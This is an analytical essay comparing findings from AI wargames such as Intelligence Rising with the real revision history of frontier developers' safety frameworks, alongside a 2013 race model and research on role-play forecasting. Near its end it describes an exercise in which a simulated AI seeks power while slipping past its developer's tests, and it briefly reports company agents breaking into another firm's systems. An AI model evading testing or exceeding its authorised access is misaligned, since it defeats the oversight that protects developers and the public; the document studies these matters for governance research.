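# AI developer wargames and the revision of safety commitments: what the games predicted and what happened

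## The games, the safety commitments and the question

In AI wargames, people play the roles of governments and AI companies as the technology grows more powerful. Researchers have run these games since the late 2010s, and in one long-running series the players acting for companies often became less careful about safety as they raced one another. In 2023, real AI companies began publishing safety policies in which they promised to add protections, or to stop, if their models became dangerous enough. They have since rewritten those policies, in Anthropic's case eight times. The players' choices in the games can therefore be compared with the companies' choices in the real race.

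### Tabletop exercises and the people who play developers

A tabletop exercise, or "game" for short, is a facilitated role-play, usually lasting a few hours, in which teams make decisions for organisations as a scenario unfolds. The form descends from military war games through the "serious games" that policy makers and firms use for strategic planning. The long-running series is Intelligence Rising. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a project page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the researcher Shahar Avin conceived the game after taking part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University then developed the design.

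A session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* describes people around a table of cards and dice, typically in four teams that represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each round of actions covers two years of game time, and a full session covers ten to fourteen years. In the earliest version, players could attempt anything, in public or in secret, and an expert facilitator narrated the result. The designers later set each actor's powers, resources and research options, and added fixed procedures for resolving actions and for random events. The early games usually ran until someone developed what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that could change most of life and society in a way nobody could reverse in practice.

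A developer player makes decisions for an AI company, in Intelligence Rising as its chief executive or a member of its executive team. The player decides how to deal with governments and rival firms and how to divide the company's resources, including how much to spend on safety while a rival advances. However, the player has no shareholders or staff to answer to, and as CSER describes the format, players don't have to publish a safety policy in an early round and amend it in a later one. Real developers did publish and later amend such policies, so players' behaviour needs some interpretation before anyone can compare it with the history of a policy document.

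CSER gives three purposes for the game: to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students, to teach them lessons from research on AI governance, and to let the researchers study how such people think about competition over AI. CSER does not list prediction, which the game is not designed for. The organisers give the teams conflicting objectives so that the session will produce futures newcomers would not have imagined. Because the scenario is built to be adversarial, it cannot by itself show how likely an adversarial future is. The outcome of a single session also depends on a handful of people, the facilitator's rulings and chance.

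The designers have not entirely rejected prediction. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), their paper on an early version of the game, credited role-play with a good forecasting record in fields such as business and politics. For AI, it claimed more modestly that role-play could reveal plausible futures, identify critical decision points and educate people. Axios reported that the games bear out the fear of runaway competition. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State, one of the game's creators, told Axios that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and added, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". Since people use the games as evidence about the real race, it is reasonable to compare the two, but not to fault the games for missing dates and details that nobody claimed to foresee.

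The evidence from the games also has limits. CSER evaluates them through surveys before and after play, observation during play and the facilitators' assessments, so the people who run the sessions also report what happened in them. The facilitators disclosed in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the study of these sessions, that they had earned a fixed rate for games with paying clients and that roughly half of the games brought in no fee. The players have included successive cohorts of doctoral students in AI as well as people at leading AI laboratories. A student playing a chief executive shows how a thoughtful outsider thinks a company would behave, which is weaker evidence than the conduct of someone who has run one.

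### How a conditional commitment works

A conditional commitment is a published promise of the form "if a model reaches this capability, we will apply these safeguards or stop". The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the promise. The safeguards protect the model against misuse and theft.

For example, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied from May 2025 to February 2026 includes a threshold for weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

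Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed in full. It carries out a comprehensive assessment if there has been a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Staff map the ways someone could use the model to do harm and run experiments, including on versions without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, because an attacker might remove that training. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it must treat the model as if it were above, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

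A model at the threshold needs the protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These have a deployment half and a security half. In plans of October 2024, Anthropic described the deployment half as four layers:

- controls on who may use the model and for what;
- automatic classifiers that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower monitoring of past conversations;
- a rapid response when someone finds a "jailbreak", a way around the protections.

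The security half should stop criminals and other attackers without state backing from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. The planned measures included a rule that no employee could access the weights alone.

If these protections are not ready, Anthropic has to delay the release and reduce the risk in the meantime as best it can, and it may also have to limit further training. Keeping the promise then puts it at a disadvantage, because the delay gives its rivals time to release. The more closely matched the companies are, the more a few months matter.

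The developer also keeps a good deal of discretion. Its staff write the threshold, design the test and judge whether the safeguards suffice. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Most importantly, the developer can amend the text, so it can avoid breaking an inconvenient promise by changing the wording in time. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and OpenAI has also called its own policy a "living document" since 2023.

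### The safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document that sets out a developer's conditional commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve developers that had published a framework.

Anthropic published the first of these commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework. Since April 2025 that framework has had two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have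 safeguards in place during development. Both thresholds apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, are the points at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections.

Governments had meanwhile obtained safety commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily agreed with the White House to test their models before release, protect the model weights and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised that, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. According to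 METR, four more companies have joined since.

The Paris deadline added two more developers to the comparison. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework a week before the summit. xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft Risk Management Framework for future models and promised an updated version within three months. The finished version came out after six months and covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control over an AI system.

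The table below lists the known versions of all five frameworks by date. Anthropic keeps its own dated list of versions, as does Google DeepMind in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI printed the dates on its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and on the successor, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Meta's first date comes from a copy of its announcement at Longterm Wiki, its second from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), and its third from its own *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The dates for the two drafts and the latest text from xAI come from the file names.

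| Date | Developer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework, first version |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 |
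| 10 February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework, draft |
| 20 February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework, draft reissued |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework |
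| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 |
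| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, later version |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |

Anthropic's list was unchanged in mid-November 2026 and Google DeepMind's in late July; Meta and xAI may have issued later texts than these. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, such as written safety cases, but the company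 does not appear to have issued a third version of the framework by then.

### Two questions about the record

A revision weakens a safety policy only if it allows the developer to do something the earlier text forbade, or to omit something it required. Frequent revision is little evidence of weakening, because a company may also rewrite its policy to correct an error, cover a new danger or tighten a rule. Several of the 23 texts in the table made only small changes.

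The first part of the question is whether the commitments weakened under competition. Answering it requires evidence that they weakened and separate evidence that rivalry was the cause, because developers had other reasons to revise them. Testing showed that some early requirements were impractical, and by the end of 2025 developers also had to meet legal requirements. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The following May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

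The other part of the question is whether the games predicted how the commitments would weaken. Many people who had never taken part in a game expected companies to cut corners under commercial pressure, so a game that predicted only a retreat would have added little. Predicting the form of the retreat would be more informative. A developer might openly drop a promise, lower its safeguards only if a rival did so first, move the threshold, or leave the text alone and release a model without the safety documents it had promised. A game in which players merely "chose speed over safety" does not distinguish between these.

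The main comparison covers 2023 to 2025, the years of the first fifteen texts in the table. The events of 2026 serve as a later check and have a separate score.

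## What players in developer roles did, and what that predicts

How company players treated safety in Intelligence Rising depended partly on their own judgement and partly on the rules, which reward a team for getting ahead.

### How a session produces its results

In each round, the four teams (two governments and two companies) negotiate. Each team then commits to two "policy actions" and a division of its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the results together. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as lobbying a government, hiring away a rival's researchers or proposing a treaty. A company that uses one action on a safety agreement has only one left for everything else.

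Each team has four scores: budget, "soft power" (influence), "hard power" (military force) and cyber power. Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of possible advances in which earlier ones unlock later ones. In the online version, the tree has one lane for AI that handles language and models the world and another for AI that learns by trial and error in complex settings. At the fourth level, the tree leads to radically transformative AI, which can be a single goal-driven agent or a large collection of specialised services. Safety technologies are separate items in the tree, so a company that researches them has less effort left for the next advance. In the early version described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, a project got one die for each unit of research talent a team assigned to it, and the dice decided whether it succeeded.

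A team can keep its policy actions or research secret, in which case the facilitator settles the result with that team in private. Other teams may find out through espionage. If the teams agree on a treaty to slow AI down, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect. Defecting is harder if the parties have put a lot of work into verification.

Each team that deploys radically transformative AI makes a separate final dice roll for safety, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If every system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one team deploying, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) with two, and about 51% with three. The 80% figure is only an illustration, because facilitators differed in how they judged the safety of a system. A company that spends a round on safety research improves everyone's odds, but only that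 company loses the time.

The online version also gave each team its own victory conditions. In one session, a team could win by staying three points ahead of every other player on one of the four scores for a full round. The facilitators call the game "implicitly" zero-sum, meaning one team's gain tends to be another's loss although no rule requires it. They write in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that they designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The race between companies is therefore partly built into the game. The players' choices about safety within the race are more informative because the rules left them open.

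### The study of 43 games

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the study's 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. All three had helped design the game, and they co-wrote the study. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between companies. The facilitators completed forms for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report to the client for about a quarter of all the games.

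The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each of the three facilitators a summary of that facilitator's own forms, and each then listed his answers to three questions, one of which asked about recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviour. Saeri then led a joint session in which the facilitators grouped and discussed the answers. The published findings are therefore what three people agreed they remembered. Terms such as "often" and "in most games" are not based on counts, and for 26 games the facilitators had no form to check their memories against. As they acknowledge, their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations, because they had shared lessons with one another for years.

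The players knew more about AI than the public does. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about the risks of AI. Only four games were for groups from AI companies, compared with seven for university courses and six for student groups. The recurring patterns come from all the games combined, so they don't show whether company employees played a developer differently from students. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* had already reported that many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but much less of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory does.

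For the later study, the facilitators collected their recollections after the last game in July 2024. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks, and the commercial race that followed ChatGPT was in its second year. News of that race may have influenced what the facilitators remembered. The paper on the early version does not have this problem. It reported that in almost all games players kept putting all the research resources they could into more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. The later study's more detailed findings about companies predate the revisions of 2025, but they cannot count as advance warning of anything that happened before the summer of 2024.

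### What the companies did

When the teams made all their research public, a race between the companies almost always followed. The company players recruited talent, poached it from each other and chose projects that would increase their capacity for further research. They also spent a fair amount of time telling governments, including the rival power's, how important AI and AI safety were. They backed up some of this by putting research into safety and sometimes setting up joint safety organisations. Still, the 2024 version of the study, as quoted by Axios, describes "firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally".

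Companies that were trying to reach radically transformative AI either ignored safety until the very end or tried to avoid funding it alone by persuading governments to invest in it or coordinate the investment. In the typical sequence the facilitators describe, a company puts most of its research into unlocking the next level. Once it is close to the final system, it rushes to work on the missing safety technologies and urges others to do the same, while it prepares to deploy.

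Deception was common among teams of every kind. In most games, players secretly used underhand methods while publicly condemning others for doing the same. The study's example is a Microsoft team that signs a treaty not to advance the frontier of AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies, which tended to act together with the state. Players rarely prioritised audits that could have exposed such behaviour. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and at least one party with strong research capacity usually broke it.

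*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators nevertheless remark that pausing development earlier in a game often averted catastrophe. Both can be true because the decisions come at different times. During an earlier pause, nobody has the final system yet, and the teams still have rounds left to build trust and check on each other. By the time a company is deciding whether to deploy, it can finish the game with one roll.

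More than one team often reaches radically transformative AI in the final round, so a company that holds back may see its rival deploy first. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it, which gave the leader another reason to hurry. The session is also nearly over, so a player who waits may have no later round in which to benefit from the caution. Real developers do face rivals who are close behind, but they have no fixed last round. The games' fixed ending is probably part of the reason no one in them delayed.

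### Six predictions

The six predictions below are inferences from what the players did, made for this comparison and worded so that the public record could contradict them. The facilitators did not publish forecasts about the safety policies of real companies.

1. Rivalry pushes safety work down or late. As competitors draw level, a developer gives safety a smaller share of its effort, or does the work later in the life of a model. Stable or growing safety work under tighter competition would contradict this.
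2. Firms stress safety in public and neglect it inside. Outsiders can seldom observe the inside of a company, so the evidence has to come from staff, from leaks or from a gap between what a company promised and what it can show that it did.
3. Firms break commitments in secret. The text stays in force, the developer ignores it, and the public learns of the breach later, if at all. A developer that announces a change to its policy before relying on the change is doing something else.
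4. Firms cut corners close to deployment. Shortened tests, unfinished safeguards and missing documents should cluster around releases.
5. Nobody delays deployment. In its strict form, this fails if a single developer holds back a finished model because of the danger it poses. A pause in training at an earlier stage does not count against it, since such pauses did occur in the games.
6. Firms try to make governments or rivals share the cost of safety. They may ask for rules that bind everyone, seek public money for safety research, or make their own restraint depend on the restraint of others.

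Some of these predictions are better supported than others. The first, fourth and sixth rest largely on the same observation about how companies behaved near the end of a game, so they could easily all prove right or all prove wrong. The third rests on broader evidence, because the facilitators saw secret breaches by many kinds of team. However, the rules made secrecy unusually easy, since a team could declare an action secret and no employee could leak it or journalist report it. The fifth is the easiest of the six to disprove, because it allows no exceptions.

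The endgame findings describe companies about to release a technology that could remake society and permanently decide the contest. No developer was in that position between 2023 and 2025, so these findings also apply to that period only by analogy. Applying them to the release of an ordinary commercial model assumes that lower stakes produce a milder version of the same behaviour. This could be wrong in either direction, because a company with less to gain from a release has less reason to cut corners but also less to fear from doing so.

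### Alphabet and the Singapore Agreement

Players gave unusually full accounts of one online session, which Gruetzemacher facilitated for participants in an AI safety training programme. The session was probably among the 43 games, and if so, it illustrates the study's findings without adding independent support. Two players jointly played the United States, and one each played China, Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent.

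Alphabet began by using its main advantage, research talent, to develop products and attract more talent. China and the United States then pressed it to be more careful. The company moved its research towards safety and spent soft power advertising itself as a responsible developer, partly hoping to recruit more people. Meanwhile, the American players spent several rounds negotiating a treaty that the group called the Singapore Agreement. Under the treaty, the United States would police research on new capabilities at Alphabet, China would do the same at Tencent, and all safety research would go into the public domain.

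The agreement had no arbiter, and it did not bind companies that no player controlled. Those companies, including OpenAI, continued to advance. Alphabet and Tencent used their influence to try to persuade the rest of the industry to stop, but they did not completely succeed, and the Alphabet player began to worry that someone else would reach transformative AI first.

China had meanwhile been building up its cyber power in secret and was close to winning outright. To prevent this, the American players agreed to let Alphabet break the treaty and research cyber weapons. Alphabet went further than agreed and researched human-level decision making, which opened the way to artificial general intelligence. Alphabet's player reasoned that the company had the most talent and had done the most safety research, so if anyone was going to build the technology, it should be Alphabet. He had also persuaded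 the United States to devote all its research talent to another safety project, on how to give an AI the values that people would hold after fuller reflection.

China responded with a cyber attack and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters. The strike left the company with one unit of talent, and its roll for artificial general intelligence failed. An American nuclear attack did not change the result, and China won through its lead in cyber power.

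The session fits some of the six predictions better than others. Alphabet did get a government to carry part of the cost of safety, and it went ahead with its final roll during a war. But it did not neglect safety research. Its player said it had done more than anyone, and he treated that work as a qualification for going first. The first prediction does not account for a developer that keeps its safety budget intact and still lets rivalry determine how fast it moves.

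The player breached the commitment openly only because he did not understand how secret actions worked. He had wanted to keep the research secret, and afterwards he regarded the openness as his largest mistake. Gruetzemacher also thought that a company with such intentions would have hidden them. The player's intentions therefore support the third prediction, although he did the opposite.

One detail fits awkwardly with the fifth prediction. After China had won, its player chose to spend years validating safety procedures before fully deploying its AI, and the safety roll succeeded. This looks like the kind of delay that the study says no team chose. The facilitators may have left it out because the danger was no longer imminent, or because it was part of the closing story rather than ordinary play. Either way, the player who waited had no rival left, which is some evidence, though from only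 one session, that competition caused the haste in the other endings.

One of the American players later said it was unsettling to have given up cooperation so easily for a slim chance of winning. He pointed out that the rules allowed only for one side to win or everyone to lose, and he wished for a version in which everyone could win together. He also said he had wavered between playing a realistic administration and an altruist who had got into government. The China player had expected the others to be cooperative and had asked for his role so he could exploit that.

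### What the games left out

In the described versions of Intelligence Rising, no company had a safety policy to amend. The nearest equivalent was a treaty, which bound several parties at once and which governments usually pushed for. After signing, a party either complied or defected. Players therefore never chose between breaking a promise in secret and rewriting it in public, which is the choice that matters most for the record of real commitments.

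The Singapore session came close to this choice once. The China player, hurrying to post a second draft of the agreement, left out a line promising that China would not hack, and the American player signed without noticing. China could then keep building up its cyber forces without breaking its word. The player who gained represented a government rather than a developer, and the change came before the agreement took effect. Even so, the episode shows that players found the wording of a commitment worth manipulating when the game gave them a text to work with.

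The study leaves out the version of the game that might have been most useful here. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a chart of policies for governing advanced AI based on recent research, but the facilitators excluded the games that used it. This was reasonable for their purposes, because it kept the rules largely constant across the 43 games. The findings, even those from sessions held in 2024, therefore come from a design that predates the first safety frameworks.

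The study's games also used a narrow range of companies: Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, all large firms with established businesses outside AI. Of the five developers in the comparison, only Google DeepMind was represented, through its owner Alphabet, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were absent. Anthropic presents itself as a company founded for safety, and a player in its position might have felt more bound by a promise, or might have reasoned, as the Alphabet player did, that a careful company ought to be in front. Axios's description of OpenAI and DeepSeek teams dates from March 2025, after the last game in the study.

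The game is also too coarse, because each round covers two years. The main comparison period would take up little more than one round, and the five developers issued fifteen texts in that time. A company player has two policy actions and one research decision per round, so players could not have produced anything like a series of small revisions, each easy to defend, even if they had held a framework.

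Exercises by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, have a more suitable pace. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part in one, describes about a dozen players and thirty-minute rounds, each covering a few months. One player was the American president, another was his chief of staff, and another represented the AI safety community. There was also a role for the AI itself, with starting values set by a dice roll. AI progress followed the forecast's timetable, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027.

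The results of these exercises vary greatly with the starting conditions. In one version, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another, China had that attitude while everyone else, including the leading AI companies, behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. The companies had tested their systems for flagrant misconduct, but the tests missed an AI that sought power while respecting certain ethical limits. A company's testing could fail in this way even if the company kept every promise it had made.

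The players in that second version used a real company document, OpenAI's Model Spec, to decide what the AI would want. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and it placed no duty on the developer to stop or to add safeguards. No published report of an AI Futures exercise appears to describe a developer player who had a safety framework to keep or amend.

Other organisations have mostly put their players in government. In the exercises behind *Infinite Potential*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, players acted as senior US national security officials. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a series that is more relevant to rivalry between developers. In that scenario, the state had publicly backed and funded the developer of a dangerous model. In the second turn, the organisers introduced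 a competitor with equal capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run its model. The government lost whatever leverage it had had in the first turn.

A developer could make the same argument for lowering its own safeguards: one company's safeguards protect people less when an equally capable model is available without them. Players in the European exercises met this argument while playing officials trying to contain a crisis. None of them appears to have had to decide, as a developer would, whether an existing promise should still hold.

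## Rival predictions and a rule for scoring

Many people already expected AI companies to retreat from their safety commitments under commercial pressure, so a retreat alone would give little reason to trust the games. A fair score for the six predictions depends on what people expected without a game. Tests of how well role-play has predicted real decisions in other fields also help.

### A race model from 2013

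*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published ten years before the first safety framework, models such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out well, so a winner that chose 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

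A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its "enmity", *e*. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary over a range, μ. If μ is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, the team that takes the most risk will usually win.

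The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose *n* teams all choose safety *s*, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous if it won, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

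If every team knows every team's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that margin divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up. The leader is therefore less careful when the second team is close behind.

The table shows the probability of disaster in a race, calculated from the published formulas. Here μ is 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest.

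| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Less enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, except that extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

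Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is easier to compare with real behaviour. In the model, the leader chooses less safety as its lead shrinks. This closely matches the first prediction drawn from the games, that developers put less effort into safety, or do the work later, as competitors catch up, so a reader of the model could have expected it without playing the games.

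The model also suggests that precautions would decline gradually. In a race that takes some time, each team reduces its precautions slightly, the others respond, and this continues until no team gains by reducing them further. In company policies, this could look like a long series of modest revisions. If the companies' record shows such a series, the race model deserves more credit than Intelligence Rising, whose two-year rounds left no room for small steps.

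The teams in the model choose their safety levels without first making any commitments, so a company that breaks a commitment in secret looks the same in the model as one that rewrites it in public or one that never made it. The games at least included treaties that players could keep or break.

### What people in the field already expected

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made the related argument that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that responsible development might therefore require them to solve a collective action problem. Everyone in such a problem would be better off if all were careful, but each has a reason to be less careful than the rest. A company that sees its position this way has an obvious motive to ask for rules that also bind its rivals, which is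 most of the sixth prediction.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who previously worked at OpenAI, said the findings from the 43-game study matched his experience at both companies. In *Import AI 388*, an October 2024 issue of his newsletter, he wrote that the difficulties in the games were very similar to those AI laboratories face every day.

His reaction is some evidence that the players behaved realistically, since he had worked inside two of the five developers. But if he already knew what the games would show, they gave him little new information. He wrote mainly about how hard it is for competitors to coordinate, and he called the need for more coordination "something everyone working in AI policy knows to be true". The findings he highlighted did not include the one about companies neglecting safety internally, so his general agreement does not confirm that finding.

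From September 2023, the companies' commitments were public, so people could also make more specific predictions. OpenAI had presented its framework as open to revision from the start, so nobody deserves much credit for predicting that it would change. Anyone who warned in 2023 or 2024 of a particular loophole, such as a clause tied to rivals' conduct, deserves more credit for predicting it than the games do. A dated warning would raise the baseline for the event it described, so the credit that later sections give the games for predicting the form of a change is an upper limit.

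Informed opinion can provide a baseline even if it predicts the future poorly, because a baseline should measure what people commonly believed, whether or not they were right. Avin, who conceived Intelligence Rising, noted in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), a survey of methods, that experts' predictions about AI tend to fare badly. He advised readers to treat expert surveys as evidence of which beliefs are prevalent at the time.

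### How well role-play predicts real decisions

In 1999, the New Zealand government, which had already separated Contact Energy from its state electricity generator, split the rest of the generator into three companies. Contact wanted to know how these new competitors would behave, so it had its executives play the managers of the generating companies. The executives ignored the results because they contradicted what they believed about the market. One of Contact's managers later said the exercise had predicted the future, as the company found out "to our cost".

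Kesten Green told this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) to introduce a systematic test. He took six real conflicts whose outcomes he knew, disguised some of them, and gave people written descriptions and a list of possible decisions. One group chose the decision they thought most likely, which Green called unaided judgement. A second group was made up of 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. People in the third group each read a description of one role, then read about the conflict and acted it out in smaller groups until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Each smaller group's decision counted as its forecast.

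The role-players' forecasts were right 64% of the time on average, against 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Picking a decision at random would have been right 27% of the time. The role-players were mostly university students with no special knowledge of the conflicts.

Critics suggested that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgment for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. He also dropped one of the original six, which involved no interaction between opposing parties. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

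| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
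| Employee's grievance over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. The most common decision among the role-playing groups was the right forecast in seven of them, compared with three for the game theorists. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his collaborator J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be. The typical guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

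The benefit seems to come from acting out the conflict with other people. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked participants only to put themselves in each party's position and predict the decision. Students were right 33% of the time and postgraduates at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, 31%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. An outsider who merely imagines what the head of an AI company would do may therefore predict much less accurately than a group that acts out the roles.

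The experiments have weaknesses. Reviewers objected to the first study's small samples and varying procedures. J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who co-wrote the race model) defended the study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), but he was not a neutral judge. He and his colleagues had collected 119 of the study's 158 role-play forecasts. He had also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green gave reasonable answers to any substantive concerns. A replication by an independent group would be more persuasive.

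Green acknowledged that eight conflicts are a small sample and that nobody could show they were representative. The game theorists do not appear to have built formal models, so the experiments tested their informed opinions more than game theory. For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was drawn up after the real decision was known, so it always included the right answer and forecasters only had to pick it from a handful of options. Someone forecasting the future of safety frameworks in 2023 had no such list.

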